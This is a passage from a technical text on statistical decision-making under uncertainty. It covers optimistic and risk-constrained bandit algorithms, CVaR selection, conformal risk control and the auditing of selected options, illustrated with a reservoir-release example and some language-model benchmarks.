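In the earlier sections, the operator collected all the data before choosing. But many decisions are made repeatedly, and each choice gives a new observation of the chosen option only. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Judging uncertain options optimistically has an advantage here that it lacks in a single choice, because the operator can use what it learns from trying them in later choices.

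### Why optimism pays when choices repeat

Suppose the reservoir operator picks a release rule every week. The old rule reliably earns 0.5 of the maximum income. A new rule earns 1 in a good week and 0 in a bad one, and the operator doesn't know how often good weeks occur. The operator tries the new rule once, then always uses the rule with the higher average so far, staying with the new one in a tie.

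If only 30% of weeks are good under the new rule, the operator drops it after 2.5 weeks on average, at a total cost of half a week's maximum income. If 70% are good, the new rule is the better one, but in 43% of repetitions a bad run at some point pushes its average below 0.5. The operator then stops using it, so its average never recovers, and the operator loses 0.2 of the maximum weekly income every week from then on. Trying an overrated option produces results that correct the estimate, but an underrated option may stay underrated because the operator may never try it again.

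The usual remedy is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means picking the option with the highest value that is still plausible given the data. An option can be picked because it is good or because the operator knows little about it. In the second case, using it supplies the missing data.

This advantage exists only when there are later choices. Suppose the operator gives the new rule a 45% chance of being the 70% kind and a 55% chance of being the 30% kind, so its expected income is 0.48 a week. With one week left, the old rule is better. With two weeks left, the operator can try the new rule, keep it after a good week and return to the old one after a bad week. That earns 1.01 on average, against 1.00 for using the old rule twice. The new rule is worth trying even though it is probably worse, because the result can change the next choice. For a single final choice, optimism and pessimism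 compare as they did for a fixed data set, where the outcome depended on which options had the most data.

### The index for rewards and for CVaR

The classic optimistic method gives each option an index and picks the option with the highest one:

$$\hat\mu_k+\sqrt{\frac{L}{n_k}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_k$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_k$ is the number of times the operator has used it, and $L$ grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is an upper confidence bound on reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give a short argument for why it wastes few rounds. Let $\mu^*$ be the mean reward of the best option and $\Delta_k$ the amount by which option k falls short of it. If the bounds hold and the operator picks option k, its index must be at least as high as that of the best option, so

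$$\mu^*\;\le\;\hat\mu_k+\sqrt{\frac{L}{n_k}}\;\le\;\mu_k+2\sqrt{\frac{L}{n_k}},\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad n_k\le\frac{4L}{\Delta_k^2}.$$

The operator therefore uses a bad option at most about $4L/\Delta_k^2$ times, which adds at most about $4L/\Delta_k$ to the total regret. Options nearly as good as the best take longer to rule out than clearly bad ones, but each use of them adds little regret.

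If the aim is the lowest CVaR, optimism means acting on a lower bound on risk. For losses between 0 and b, the simplest index, U-UCB by Cassel and colleagues, subtracts a margin from the estimated CVaR, and the operator picks the option with the lowest result:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta-\frac{b}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{C\ln t}{2n_k}},$$

where t is the current round and C is a constant. The margin grows with 1/β. By the same argument as before, the number of uses it takes to rule out a bad option grows with 1/β². At a tail fraction of 5%, that is 400 times as many as for a mean with the same gap.

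Tamkin and colleagues' CVaR-UCB replaces the fixed margin with the DKW band. To get the lower bound, the operator discards the largest share ε of the observed losses and averages the next share β. In the earlier sample of 1,000 runs, the worst 50 losses were all 0.2, so the estimated CVaR at β = 5% is 0.2. If all the other losses were zero and δ is also 5%, discarding the 38.7 largest losses gives a lower bound of 0.045, whereas the fixed margin gives a negative number, which is uninformative.

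The optimistic bound on CVaR requires only a minimum loss, which is usually zero, whereas an upper bound requires a maximum. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) accordingly notes that CVaR-UCB can handle distributions that are unbounded on one side, such as the lognormal.

A maize-farming experiment in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* shows how much the choice of index matters. The options are four planting dates in a crop simulator, on poor soil without irrigation, and the aim is to maximize the average yield in the worst fraction β of seasons. The date with the highest mean yield is not the best at any of the three values of β tested. The table gives the total shortfall in CVaR after 10,000 choices, in tonnes per hectare. The column for random picking is calculated from the published yields.

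| Tail fraction | Random picking | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,200 | 3,128 | 760 | 192 |
| 20% | 6,030 | 4,867 | 1,024 | 202 |
| 80% | 3,700 | 1,411 | 888 | 287 |

At a tail fraction of 5%, U-UCB does barely better than picking dates at random. The maximum yield in the experiment is 10 tonnes, so even with C = 1 and after 2,500 trials of each date, the margin is about 8.6 tonnes, while the dates differ by at most 0.54 tonnes. The margin makes up almost all of the index, so U-UCB keeps rotating through the dates.

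The method in the last column uses random weights instead of a confidence bound. It adds the maximum possible yield to each option's list of observed yields, weights all of these values randomly, calculates each option's CVaR from the weighted values and picks the option with the highest CVaR. When an option has few observations, the random weights strongly affect its CVaR, so a barely tested option is sometimes picked. The paper proves that, for bounded continuous yields, the method's regret approaches the lowest possible in the long run.

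A confidence bound can also avoid part of the 1/β margin. Only about a fraction β of runs contributes to CVaR, so a bound that uses the variance of that contribution has a margin that grows with 1/√β, as Brown's does. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* proves that with such a bound as the index, the main term of the regret also grows with 1/√β. At β = 5%, the factor is about 4.5 instead of 20.

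### Adding a limit

None of these indices stops the operator from trying a dangerous option. With a risk limit, a learning method has two costs, regret and violations. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, measure both round by round and count only the positive part:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t (u^*-u_t)_+,\qquad \text{violations}=\sum_t (R_t-c)_+,$$

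where $u_t$ and $R_t$ are the true utility and risk of the option used in round t, $u^*$ is the utility of the best option within the limit, and c is the limit. Without the positive part, a very safe week would cancel out a dangerous one. That is reasonable for a budget, but someone whose house flooded in March gains nothing from a dry April. The risk in all the designs below except the last is an expected cost, which covers failure rates but not VaR or CVaR.

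Wu and colleagues require the running total of expected reward to stay above a share 1 − γ of what a default option would have earned, in every round. Their example is a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue while it tests new web pages. Each round, the company finds the option with the highest optimistic index and makes a pessimistic estimate of what its running total would be after using it. If that estimate is above the required level, the company uses the option. Otherwise, it uses the default.

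Each round with the default builds up a reserve. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round, γ is 10%, and an untested option might earn nothing. Each default round adds 0.05 to the reserve and the first trial could use up 0.45, so the company can try the option in the tenth round. With γ at 1%, it would have to wait until the hundredth. This caution adds regret of order $KL/(\gamma\mu_0)$, where $\mu_0$ is the default's mean reward. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Building up the whole reserve before experimenting is worse, since it multiplies the main part of the regret by about $1/(\gamma\mu_0)$.

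This limit protects total income. It allows a disastrous trial as long as earlier rounds earned enough to cover the loss, so it suits a company with cash reserves better than a dam.

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) adds a separate cost with a limit $c$ in every round. In each round, the operator chooses among the options at random, with probabilities that maximise the upper bound on expected reward while keeping the upper bound on expected cost within $c$. Using upper bounds is optimistic for reward and pessimistic for cost. One option must be known to be safe, with a cost $c_0$ below the limit.

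Randomising is what lets the operator learn about untested options. Suppose the cost is the probability of a flood, the limit is 20% and the safe rule never floods. Even if the operator assumes that an untested rule always floods, using it with a probability of 20% keeps the expected cost within the limit. In general, the allowed probability is

$$\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}.$$

This falls to 5.9% if the safe rule itself floods 15% of the time, and to 1.2% if it floods 19% of the time. The operator learns more slowly when the safe rule's flood rate is closer to the limit.

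The regret bound contains the same dependence, for a related reason. Pessimism about cost may exclude the best mixture of options, and the method then has to find a permitted mixture that still looks at least as good. Pacchiano and colleagues ensure this by multiplying the optimistic margin on reward by

$$1+\frac{2}{c-c_0}.$$

After T rounds with K options, the regret is then at most of order $\sqrt{KT}/(c-c_0)$, ignoring logarithms. With a limit of 50% and a safe option that never fails, the multiplier is 5. With a limit of 2% it is 101, and if the safe option fails 1% of the time it is 201. These bounds are for the worst case, and actual regret can be far lower. But some increase in worst-case regret as $c_0$ approaches $c$ is unavoidable, since Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret lower than order $1/(c-c_0)^2$.

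**Violations that stop.** Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, limit the running total of expected costs at every point in time. The operator keeps a tally Q of how far costs have exceeded the limit so far, and picks the option with the highest value of

$$\text{optimistic reward}-\frac{Q}{V_t}\times\text{cost}.$$

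When the tally is high, costs weigh more and the operator turns to lower-cost options. The weight $V_t$ grows with √t, so a tally of a given size counts less against reward as time passes. The pessimism is in the tally, to which the operator adds a small extra amount each round, as if costs were slightly higher than they are. These amounts shrink with 1/√t, but their sum grows with √t, and after a fixed number of rounds it exceeds any early overrun. From then on, the expected running total of costs stays within the limit.

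The guarantee covers only the running total, so single rounds can exceed the limit if rounds with lower costs offset them. The main version of the algorithm also assumes that the operator sees every option's cost before choosing. An extension covers costs that the operator sees only after choosing, if they are linear in known features of the options.

The fixed number of rounds can be very large, depending on the slack, which is how far below the limit some feasible policy can stay. With one limit and a slack of 0.5, the published formula guarantees that violations end after about 250,000 rounds. With one limit and a slack of 0.02, it takes about six billion. Violations can end much sooner in simulations. Liu and colleagues used real data to simulate assigning hospital patients to wards, with a reward for each patient who did not return within 30 days. In a representative run of 10,000 rounds,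 violations of the capacity, fairness and nursing limits ended after 32, 50 and 54 rounds, respectively. They set the constants for this run by hand rather than using the values from their theorem.

Chen and colleagues use optimistic estimates of both reward and safety. In each round, the operator considers every option that could plausibly be within the limit and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. This method doesn't need a known safe option to start from. It may use an unsafe option until the data rule it out, but the argument that limits the use of a bad option in the ordinary problem applies here too.

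For a fixed list of options, both regret and violations grow only with the square of log T and are inversely proportional to a gap. For each wrong option, consider how far its utility falls below the best and how far its risk exceeds the limit. The gap is the smallest value, across the wrong options, of the larger of these two differences. A high-utility option just over the limit therefore causes the most trouble, as it did in the single choice.

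The problem is harder when the operator can choose any point on a continuous scale, such as a dose, because after t rounds the operator can locate the limit only to within about 1/√t. Erring on the safe side loses some benefit and erring on the other side exceeds the limit, so in the worst case regret or violations must grow with √T for any method. With double optimism, nearly all of this growth is in violations.

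In the paper's simulation, the decision maker chooses two quantities between 0 and 1. The second must not exceed 0.5, a limit the method has to learn from noisy feedback. Chen and colleagues compare their method with Safe-LTS, a method by Moradipari and colleagues that is pessimistic about cost. They ran each method 30 times, for 10,000 rounds each time.

| Method | Total regret | Total violations |
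|---|---|---|
| Safe-LTS | over 7,000 | 0 |
| Double optimism | about 0 | about 800 |

The best choice earns 2 per round, so Safe-LTS earned less than two-thirds of the attainable reward. Double optimism exceeded the limit of 0.5 by an average of 0.08 per round, or 16% of the limit. Most of the excess came early, and after about 5,000 rounds the choices rarely exceeded the limit by more than 0.05. These results come from one small example chosen by the method's inventors. The method also becomes slow when there are many unknown limits.

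The designs differ in what they limit as much as in how cautious they are. In every row of the table except the last, "order" leaves out constants and logarithms of T. Throughout the table, d is the number of features that describe an option.

| Design | What the limit applies to | What the operator must know | Order of regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Running total of reward | A default option | √(KT) + K/(γμ₀) | None, with high probability |
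| Pacchiano and colleagues | Expected cost of each round's mixture | A safe option | √(KT)/(c − c₀) | None, with high probability |
| Liu and colleagues, one limit | Running total of cost | The slack | (d + 1/slack)√T | Total excess ends after a fixed number of rounds |
| Chen and colleagues, fixed list | Each option used, every round | No safe option needed | d²(log T)²/gap | Same order as regret |

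### Two rules, week by week

A small example shows what the operator gains from violations. The loss is minor flooding of meadows, which is allowed in at most 20% of weeks. This limit applies to the rule used in each week, so the operator can't meet it by randomising between rules. The old rule never causes flooding and earns 0.30. The new rule earns 0.80, but nobody knows how often it causes flooding.

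An operator who is pessimistic about risk starts with an upper bound of 100% for the new rule, which is above the limit, and so uses the old rule. This produces no data on the new rule, so its bound stays at 100% and the operator uses the old rule every week. If the new rule is safe, with a flooding rate of 10%, the operator loses 0.50 a week indefinitely, or 26 weeks' maximum income every year. Optimism about the reward doesn't help, because the risk bound excludes the new rule before rewards are considered. Pessimistic methods such as Safe-LTS avoid this problem by assuming that similar actions have similar costs, so that trying cautious actions gives information about bolder ones, but this doesn't work when the options are unrelated.

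An operator who is optimistic about both starts with a lower bound of 0% and uses the new rule at once. The operator can decide when to stop using it with the betting method described earlier, which stays valid however often the operator checks. The evidence starts at 1. Each flood multiplies it by 2.5, and each dry week multiplies it by 0.625. If it reaches 20, the operator drops the new rule permanently. The bet is fair at a flooding rate of exactly 20%, so a rule within the limit has at most a 5% chance of being dropped.

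Suppose the new rule is in fact unsafe and floods in half of all weeks. If floods and dry weeks happen to alternate, the record looks like this:

| Week | Flood? | Evidence that the new rule exceeds the limit | Next week's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2.5 | new |
| 2 | no | 1.6 | new |
| 3 | yes | 3.9 | new |
| 4 | no | 2.4 | new |
| 5 | yes | 6.1 | new |
| 6 | no | 3.8 | new |
| 7 | yes | 9.5 | new |
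| 8 | no | 6.0 | new |
| 9 | yes | 14.9 | new |
| 10 | no | 9.3 | new |
| 11 | yes | 23.3 | old |

When weekly outcomes are random, the operator drops the unsafe rule within 11 weeks about half the time, and after 15 weeks on average. About 7.4 floods occur in those 15 weeks, between four and five more than the 3 expected at the permitted rate. If the new rule is safe, with a flooding rate of 10%, the operator earns the extra 0.50 from the first week and drops the rule by mistake in about 0.1% of repetitions.

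The extra floods are a one-time harm, while the pessimist's loss grows every week. After ten years, a pessimist who could have used a safe new rule has lost the equivalent of 260 weeks of maximum income. If few weeks remain or new rules are usually unsafe, pessimism may be the better policy.

If the limit applied to the average over a randomised choice, Pacchiano and colleagues' approach would be a compromise. The operator would start by using the new rule in one week out of five and raise the share as the upper bound on its flooding rate fell. The operator would need at least 14 flood-free weeks with the new rule to show with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 20%. Collecting those 14 weeks would take about 33 weeks if there were no floods, ignoring the correction for repeated checks. The operator would learn more slowly than a double optimist, but would keep the expected flooding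 rate within the limit throughout.

### When a violation is a disaster

Double optimism did little damage in this example because floods were common and harmless. Suppose instead that the loss is a severe flood, the limit is 1% of weeks and the new rule's true rate is 2%. With bets suited to these rates, the operator would need at least 765 weeks on average to reach the same level of evidence. About 15 severe floods would occur in that time, roughly eight more than the limit allows. When failures are rare, nearly all the evidence against an unsafe option comes from its failures.

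Chen and colleagues defend small violations of the limit on two grounds. First, limits are seldom sharp. If doctors regard a certain fall in a liver score as safe, a slightly larger fall will have nearly the same effect. Second, a limit on the mean already accepts some bad outcomes, so exceeding it slightly won't add many. They note that the second argument requires the variation around the mean to be light-tailed, which a decision maker worried about rare, severe losses usually can't assume. Their case for double optimism is therefore convincing for web pages and many dosing decisions, but much weaker for choosing by tail risk.

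*Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) puts the limit on the tail. Its method is designed to earn a high mean reward without frequently using options whose CVaR breaks the limit, and it explores by drawing at random from a posterior. The analysis assumes normally distributed outcomes, so the mean and standard deviation determine CVaR, and data from ordinary weeks can be used to estimate how bad the worst weeks are. This assumption removes the main difficulty of learning about tails, but it is hard to justify for flood damage, where many weeks cause no loss and a few cause enormous losses.

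## Reducing needless caution and checking the selection

An operator can often recover some of the utility lost to uncertainty without taking more risk. The operator can use a tighter bound for each option, Holm's procedure or a good testing order. The operator can also test fewer options, move runs to where they matter, borrow data from related cells or accept a weaker kind of guarantee. Each method depends on an assumption the operator has to check.

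### Dropping options before the test

Suppose the operator has 40,000 runs for one season, or 2,000 for each of 20 rules, and a failure-rate limit of 1%. Five of the rules fail 0.5% of the time and the other 15 fail 5%. If the operator tests all 20 with the union correction, each good rule has a 33% chance of passing.

Now suppose the operator first tests each rule in a 200-run pilot and drops every rule with four or more failures. This removes a bad rule about 99% of the time and a good one about 2% of the time. If five rules are left, each gets 7,200 of the remaining 36,000 runs, and the operator corrects for five rules instead of twenty. A good rule that survives the pilot then passes more than 99% of the time.

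Most of this gain comes from moving runs to the surviving rules. If each rule keeps only its own remaining 1,800 runs, the chance of passing is about 46%.

The final bounds must not use data from the pilot runs. Mistakes in the pilot can then reduce utility but not safety. In the earlier example with 24 options, using separate data to narrow the list to four would have allowed option A to pass, so the operator would not have had to settle for the nearly empty reservoir.

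### Sending runs where the choice is still open

With a pilot, the operator decides only once how to divide the runs. In sequential elimination, the operator runs every remaining option once per round and drops an option when its estimate trails the leader's by more than twice the margin of error. The margins have to hold in every round, so Hepworth, Atkinson and Szechtman (2017), in *A Sequential Elimination Approach to Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk Selection*, allow each of K options a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²K) in round n. These probabilities add up to δ over all options and rounds, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

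In their method, the decision maker fixes a CVaR, such as an average loss of 10 million dollars. For each option, the method finds the level beyond which losses average that amount. It then ranks the options by this level or by the share of outcomes beyond it, rather than looking for the lowest CVaR.

The proof requires a known range of losses and a probability density of at least ζ > 0 everywhere in that range, so it doesn't cover flood damage that is exactly zero in most runs. When ranking by the level, the guarantee also requires 1/(ζψ)² times as many runs as finding the best mean, where ψ is a lower bound on the distance between the level and the CVaR. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a CVaR of 0.8, the paper's formula gives ψ = 0.011 and a factor of 8,100. The true distance is 0.2, which would give a factor of 25, so most of the increase in runs comes from a loose step in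 the proof.

A more efficient method, from a 2021 conference paper, does look for the lowest CVaR. Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, calculate from the data so far which division of runs would most quickly separate the apparent winner from its closest rivals, and sample accordingly. They measure the evidence by how far the data are from the nearest set of loss distributions under which a different option would be safest. After n runs, the operator stops if this evidence exceeds

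$$\ln\frac{K-1}{\delta}+5\ln(n+1)+2,$$

and then picks the option with the lowest estimated CVaR. This is the wrong option with probability at most δ. As δ shrinks, the expected number of runs approaches the lowest that any method with this guarantee can achieve.

The method needs a known upper bound on a moment of the loss of order slightly above one. Agrawal and colleagues show that without such a bound, any method with the same guarantee needs an infinite number of runs on average to find the option with the lowest CVaR. Finding the option with the lowest VaR doesn't require this bound. In their experiments, the number of runs grew in proportion to the number of options and was sensitive to the assumed bound.

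The theoretical minimum can be a poor guide to how many runs to plan for. For one test problem with three options, the paper's formulas give a minimum of about 80 runs at δ = 5%, but about 2,200 with the slowly growing terms in the stopping threshold. Agrawal and colleagues report that the average number of runs came close to the minimum, especially after this adjustment. An operator should probably plan with the larger figure.

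Neither method uses a risk limit. If two release rules have nearly the same CVaR, both methods keep running them to determine which is safer, even if both rules are clearly within the operator's limit. The operator should instead concentrate on useful options whose approval is still in doubt and easy to settle. Among the four options compared earlier, that would be B, which was close to passing, rather than D.

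Adding runs until an option passes requires a bound that stays valid under repeated checks, such as the betting bound. Agrawal and colleagues also give one for CVaR. It is the highest CVaR of any distribution that satisfies the moment limit and is close enough to the data.

### Restarting runs in the middle

When runs are expensive, the evaluator may be able to start them from a chosen point. For example, an evaluator can start a reservoir simulation with a nearly full reservoir in April instead of waiting for one to occur, or give a language model a half-finished answer to review. The preprint *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide queries among such starting points.

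For each starting point g, the method estimates how much the random result of one step changes the final CVaR. Let $\sigma_g$ be the standard deviation of this effect and $n_g$ the number of queries. The variance of the CVaR estimate is then approximately

$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g},$$

which is smallest when $n_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$. If only one of ten starting points affects the tail, putting nearly all queries there reduces the variance to a tenth of what an even split gives.

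The evaluator has to estimate $\sigma_g$ from a pilot. A short pilot can miss a rare disaster, and the evaluator then gives that starting point too few queries. An "anchored" version protects against this by averaging the calculated shares with shares based on how often runs visit each point. The table gives the squared error relative to an even split in a test with ten starting points and 400 queries for each, including the pilot.

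| Influence on the tail | Tail-influence sampling | Anchored version | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 4.30 | 1.52 | 0.95 |
| Partly concentrated | 3.15 | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| All at one starting point | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

On simulated navigation and inventory problems, the basic method needed two to four times fewer queries than complete runs for the same accuracy. In language-model workflows that answer questions about financial reports, the anchored version needed two to ten times fewer than an even split. This second saving doesn't depend on targeting the tail, as an equally careful method that targeted the mean was more accurate in 15 of the 16 settings compared. When bad outcomes are rarer than the tail fraction, the tail contains all of them, so CVaR moves exactly with the mean.

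Bourigault and colleagues estimate the CVaR of one fixed option at a time. Their method doesn't provide an upper bound that holds for small samples, so the operator would still need one before approving an option. They also drew the language-model queries from stored response distributions, so the savings don't measure how much computing the method would save in live use.

### Pooling related cells

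With 100 cells, the operator may have too few runs in each. The operator can then shrink the cells' estimated failure rates with a hierarchical model whose prior is fitted to data from all the cells.

Suppose one release rule has only 100 runs in each of two seasons, and the limit is 2%. From the other 98 cells, the operator has estimated that failure rates average 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points between cells. With a beta distribution as the prior, the results are:

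| Season | Failures | Exact 95% bound, own runs only | Pooled estimate | Pooled 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0 in 100 | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Late snowmelt | 4 in 100 | 8.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

Pooling helps in autumn, when the rule never failed but had too few runs to pass on that season's data alone. But the rule also passes on the pooled bound in the late-snowmelt season, when it failed at twice the permitted rate. The model treats most of the four failures as chance because its data include 98 safer cells. If the rule's true failure rate in that season is 4%, it will have seven or fewer failures about 95% of the time, and it would pass on the pooled bound in every such case.

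The pooled bound is right 95% of the time on average over cells that come from the assumed distribution, but this guarantee doesn't cover a season that is different in kind. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, found a similar problem in simulations based on economic mobility in American neighbourhoods. Shrinkage with a normal prior reduced the bias in the estimates for the selected neighbourhoods but didn't eliminate it.

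The operator can check each cell against the model. Under the model, the probability of four or more failures in 100 runs is 0.4%, which suggests that late snowmelt may not belong in the pool. But among 100 cells, at least one such count would occur by chance about a third of the time, so it makes sense to run that cell more and judge it on its own data. Pooling is safer for deciding where to send runs than for final approval.

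### Accepting a guarantee on average risk

The bounds so far limit how often the operator approves an unsafe option. Conformal risk control limits only the average loss, taken over both the calibration samples and future cases. It requires less data, but the options have to lie along a single scale.

Let λ be a setting such that raising it never increases the loss in any case. Each loss is between 0 and b, and the operator has n calibration cases. The method chooses the lowest λ for which

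$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+b\Big)\le c.$$

The operator adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss, b, and requires the average to stay within the limit c. If the operator already knew the loss in the next case, they could choose the lowest λ that kept the average over all n + 1 cases within c. That λ would be no higher than the one actually chosen, because the next loss is at most b. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ would be at most c. Raising λ never increases a loss, so the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most c.

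For a failure limit of 1%, this method can accept a setting after 99 cases without a failure, compared with 299 for a 95% bound. A setting with a true failure rate of 2% has a 13.5% chance of showing no failures in 99 cases. If the operator otherwise uses a fallback that never fails, the failure rate averaged over repeated tests is only 0.27%, but in 13.5% of those tests the operator ends up using a setting that fails at twice the limit. The method also can't choose among 20 unrelated release rules, because they don't lie on one scale of increasing safety.

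**Sending hard questions to a better model.** *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses the method to save money on language models. A cheap model scores the possible answers to a question. If no other answer scores within λ of the top-scoring answer, the system uses the top-scoring answer. Otherwise, a more expensive model chooses among the answers within λ of the top score. A higher λ sends more questions to the expensive model.

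They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, using gpt-4.1-nano as the cheap model and gpt-4.1 as the expensive one. The loss is 1 when the cheap model excludes a correct answer that the expensive model would have chosen. They calibrated λ on 400 questions and repeated the test 30 times.

| Limit on the average loss | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Sent to the expensive model |
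|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 55.9% | $0.03 | 0% |
| 25% | 62.1% | $0.19 | 28% |
| 10% | 76.6% | $0.41 | 62% |
| 5% | 80.6% | $0.52 | 79% |
| Expensive model only | 83.3% | $0.62 | 100% |

With a limit of 10%, accuracy fell by only 6.7 points, partly because the cheap model sometimes answers correctly where the expensive one doesn't. Compared with sending questions at random for the same cost, the method gained 1.6 to 3.1 points at limits of 5% to 20% and lost 1.1 points at 25%. Overman and Bayati say they aim to meet the requirement "with high confidence", but the theorem they rely on limits only the expected loss.

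**Keeping more answers.** Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, apply a similar idea to language models that answer only when their uncertainty is low. The aim is to limit the share of wrong answers among those given. Their method accepts the highest uncertainty threshold for which, on the calibration data,

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}+1}{\text{answers accepted}}\le c.$$

If no threshold qualifies, the system gives no answers. With a 5% limit and no errors, a threshold can qualify after 20 accepted answers, but under a 95% exact bound it needs 59. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each method kept at a 5% limit on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

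| Model | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson | LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 39.1 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 62.4 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 95.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Across the models for which a threshold qualified, LEC kept between 0.6 and 9.8 percentage points more correct answers than Clopper–Pearson. With limits of 20% or more, all methods kept nearly every answer, so the gain matters only when the limit is tight.

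The error rate among accepted answers was also closer to the limit with LEC. For Qwen2.5-3B at a 10% limit, it averaged 9.9% with LEC and 8.8% with Clopper–Pearson. An average this close to the limit suggests that many of the individual thresholds produced error rates above it.

The theorem behind LEC is also too strong as stated. Under the theorem, an accepted answer is wrong with probability at most c whenever the calibration and test data are exchangeable. Suppose c is 5%, the model is wrong 10% of the time, and its uncertainty scores carry no information. The 20 most confident calibration answers are still all correct in 12% of samples, and a threshold then qualifies. The accepted test answers are still wrong 10% of the time, and the cases where the system gives no answers don't reduce this share. Wang and colleagues measured average error rates below c, but their scores were informative.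 With weak scores or few calibration cases, the stated guarantee shouldn't replace a bound.

An average guarantee suits a service that handles thousands of similar questions and recalibrates often, but it is a poor fit for the reservoir operator, who calibrates once and must keep using the result.

### Auditing the choice

An audit starts before the test, when the operator writes down the loss, the tail fraction, the risk limit, δ, the list of options, the fallback and the number of runs. Small changes made afterwards can decide the outcome. In the example with four options, raising the limit from 2% to 2.36% would have changed the choice from A to B, and an operator who liked B could easily have found a reason to raise it.

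After the selection, the operator tests the chosen option again on fresh runs, without correcting for the number of options on the list. Suppose the operator picks option A, which did not meet the 2% limit after the correction for 24 options, and tests it on 1,000 new runs. Option A passes with 12 floods or fewer, which happens about 79% of the time if its true flood rate is 1%.

Sometimes no fresh data exist, as with a finished clinical trial. Andrews and colleagues then use the fact that an option with the lowest estimate must have had an estimate below the runner-up's. Given that it won, its estimate follows a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's value. If the winner's estimate is x, the runner-up's is y and the winner's standard error is s, the 95% upper bound on the winner's true risk is the R that solves

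$$\frac{\Phi\big((x-R)/s\big)}{\Phi\big((y-R)/s\big)}=0.05,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the two estimates have independent errors. The bound depends heavily on how close the race was:

| Runner-up's lead over the winner in estimated risk | Upper bound above the winner's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard errors | 6.1 standard errors |
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| Very large | 1.6 |

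When the winner is clear, this bound is almost the same as the ordinary one. A union correction for 20 options adds 2.8 standard errors regardless of the gap, so it gives the lower of the two upper bounds when the gap is less than about 1.2 standard errors. The operator can't choose whichever bound is lower after seeing the gap. Andrews and colleagues therefore construct a hybrid of the two approaches, and in their simulations its intervals were typically shorter than those from either one.

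The correction can be large in practice. Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Karlan and List on matching charitable donations. Their corrected estimates for the best treatment were below its ordinary confidence interval.

The method relies on approximately normal estimates, so it doesn't suit a release rule with no failures or a CVaR estimate based on ten tail runs. It also has to match how the operator chose. If utilities are known and the operator chose the most useful option among those with estimates below a cutoff, the cutoff replaces the runner-up's value in the formula.

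### Reporting whether the caution was worthwhile

The operator can divide the chosen option's risk in the new test by the risk limit. A ratio above 1 suggests that the option is unsafe. A ratio far below 1 suggests that the procedure was stricter than necessary or that no useful option had a risk near the limit. The ratio has sampling error. With 10 failures in 2,000 fresh runs and a limit of 1%, the ratio is 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.92.

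If the operator applies the same procedure to many choices, the report should also state how often the procedure abstained and whether the cause was a lack of data or proven excess risk. The average utility has to include the fallback's utility for every abstention. Otherwise, a procedure that approves only the easiest cases will look better than it is.

Plug-in selection usually takes more risk than conservative selection, so comparing only their average utilities is unfair. A better comparison tightens plug-in selection's limit on estimated risk until both methods approve unsafe options equally often. Suppose conservative selection has an average utility of 0.62 with 1% unsafe approvals, and plug-in selection has 0.74 with 12%. If a tighter limit brings plug-in selection to 1% unsafe approvals and a utility of 0.60, the bounds have added 0.02. If its utility is 0.62 instead, the bounds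 have added nothing beyond what a stricter limit achieves. The second result is expected when every option has the same number of samples and risk is estimated by counting failures, because the bounds and the estimates then rank the options identically.

The operator should tune the tighter limit on data not used for the comparison. There may also be no tighter limit that achieves the same safety, as happened in the ride-hailing simulation.

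The two methods are best compared on the choices where they disagree. They often choose the same option, and those cases provide no evidence about which method is better. Suppose a company with 40 dams makes 200 choices, one for each dam and season, and the methods agree on 180 of them. In the other 20, the cautious choice lowers CVaR by 5 million dollars on average. Averaged over all 200, the reduction is only 0.5 million dollars, which is easy to overlook when CVaR varies by tens of millions between dams.

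The company should therefore report the number of disagreements and the average difference in those cases. It should compare the two chosen rules for the same dam and season on the same simulated storms, so that differences between dams and between storms cancel. If the cautious choice is safer in 15 of the 20 pairs, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable only 2.1% of the time.

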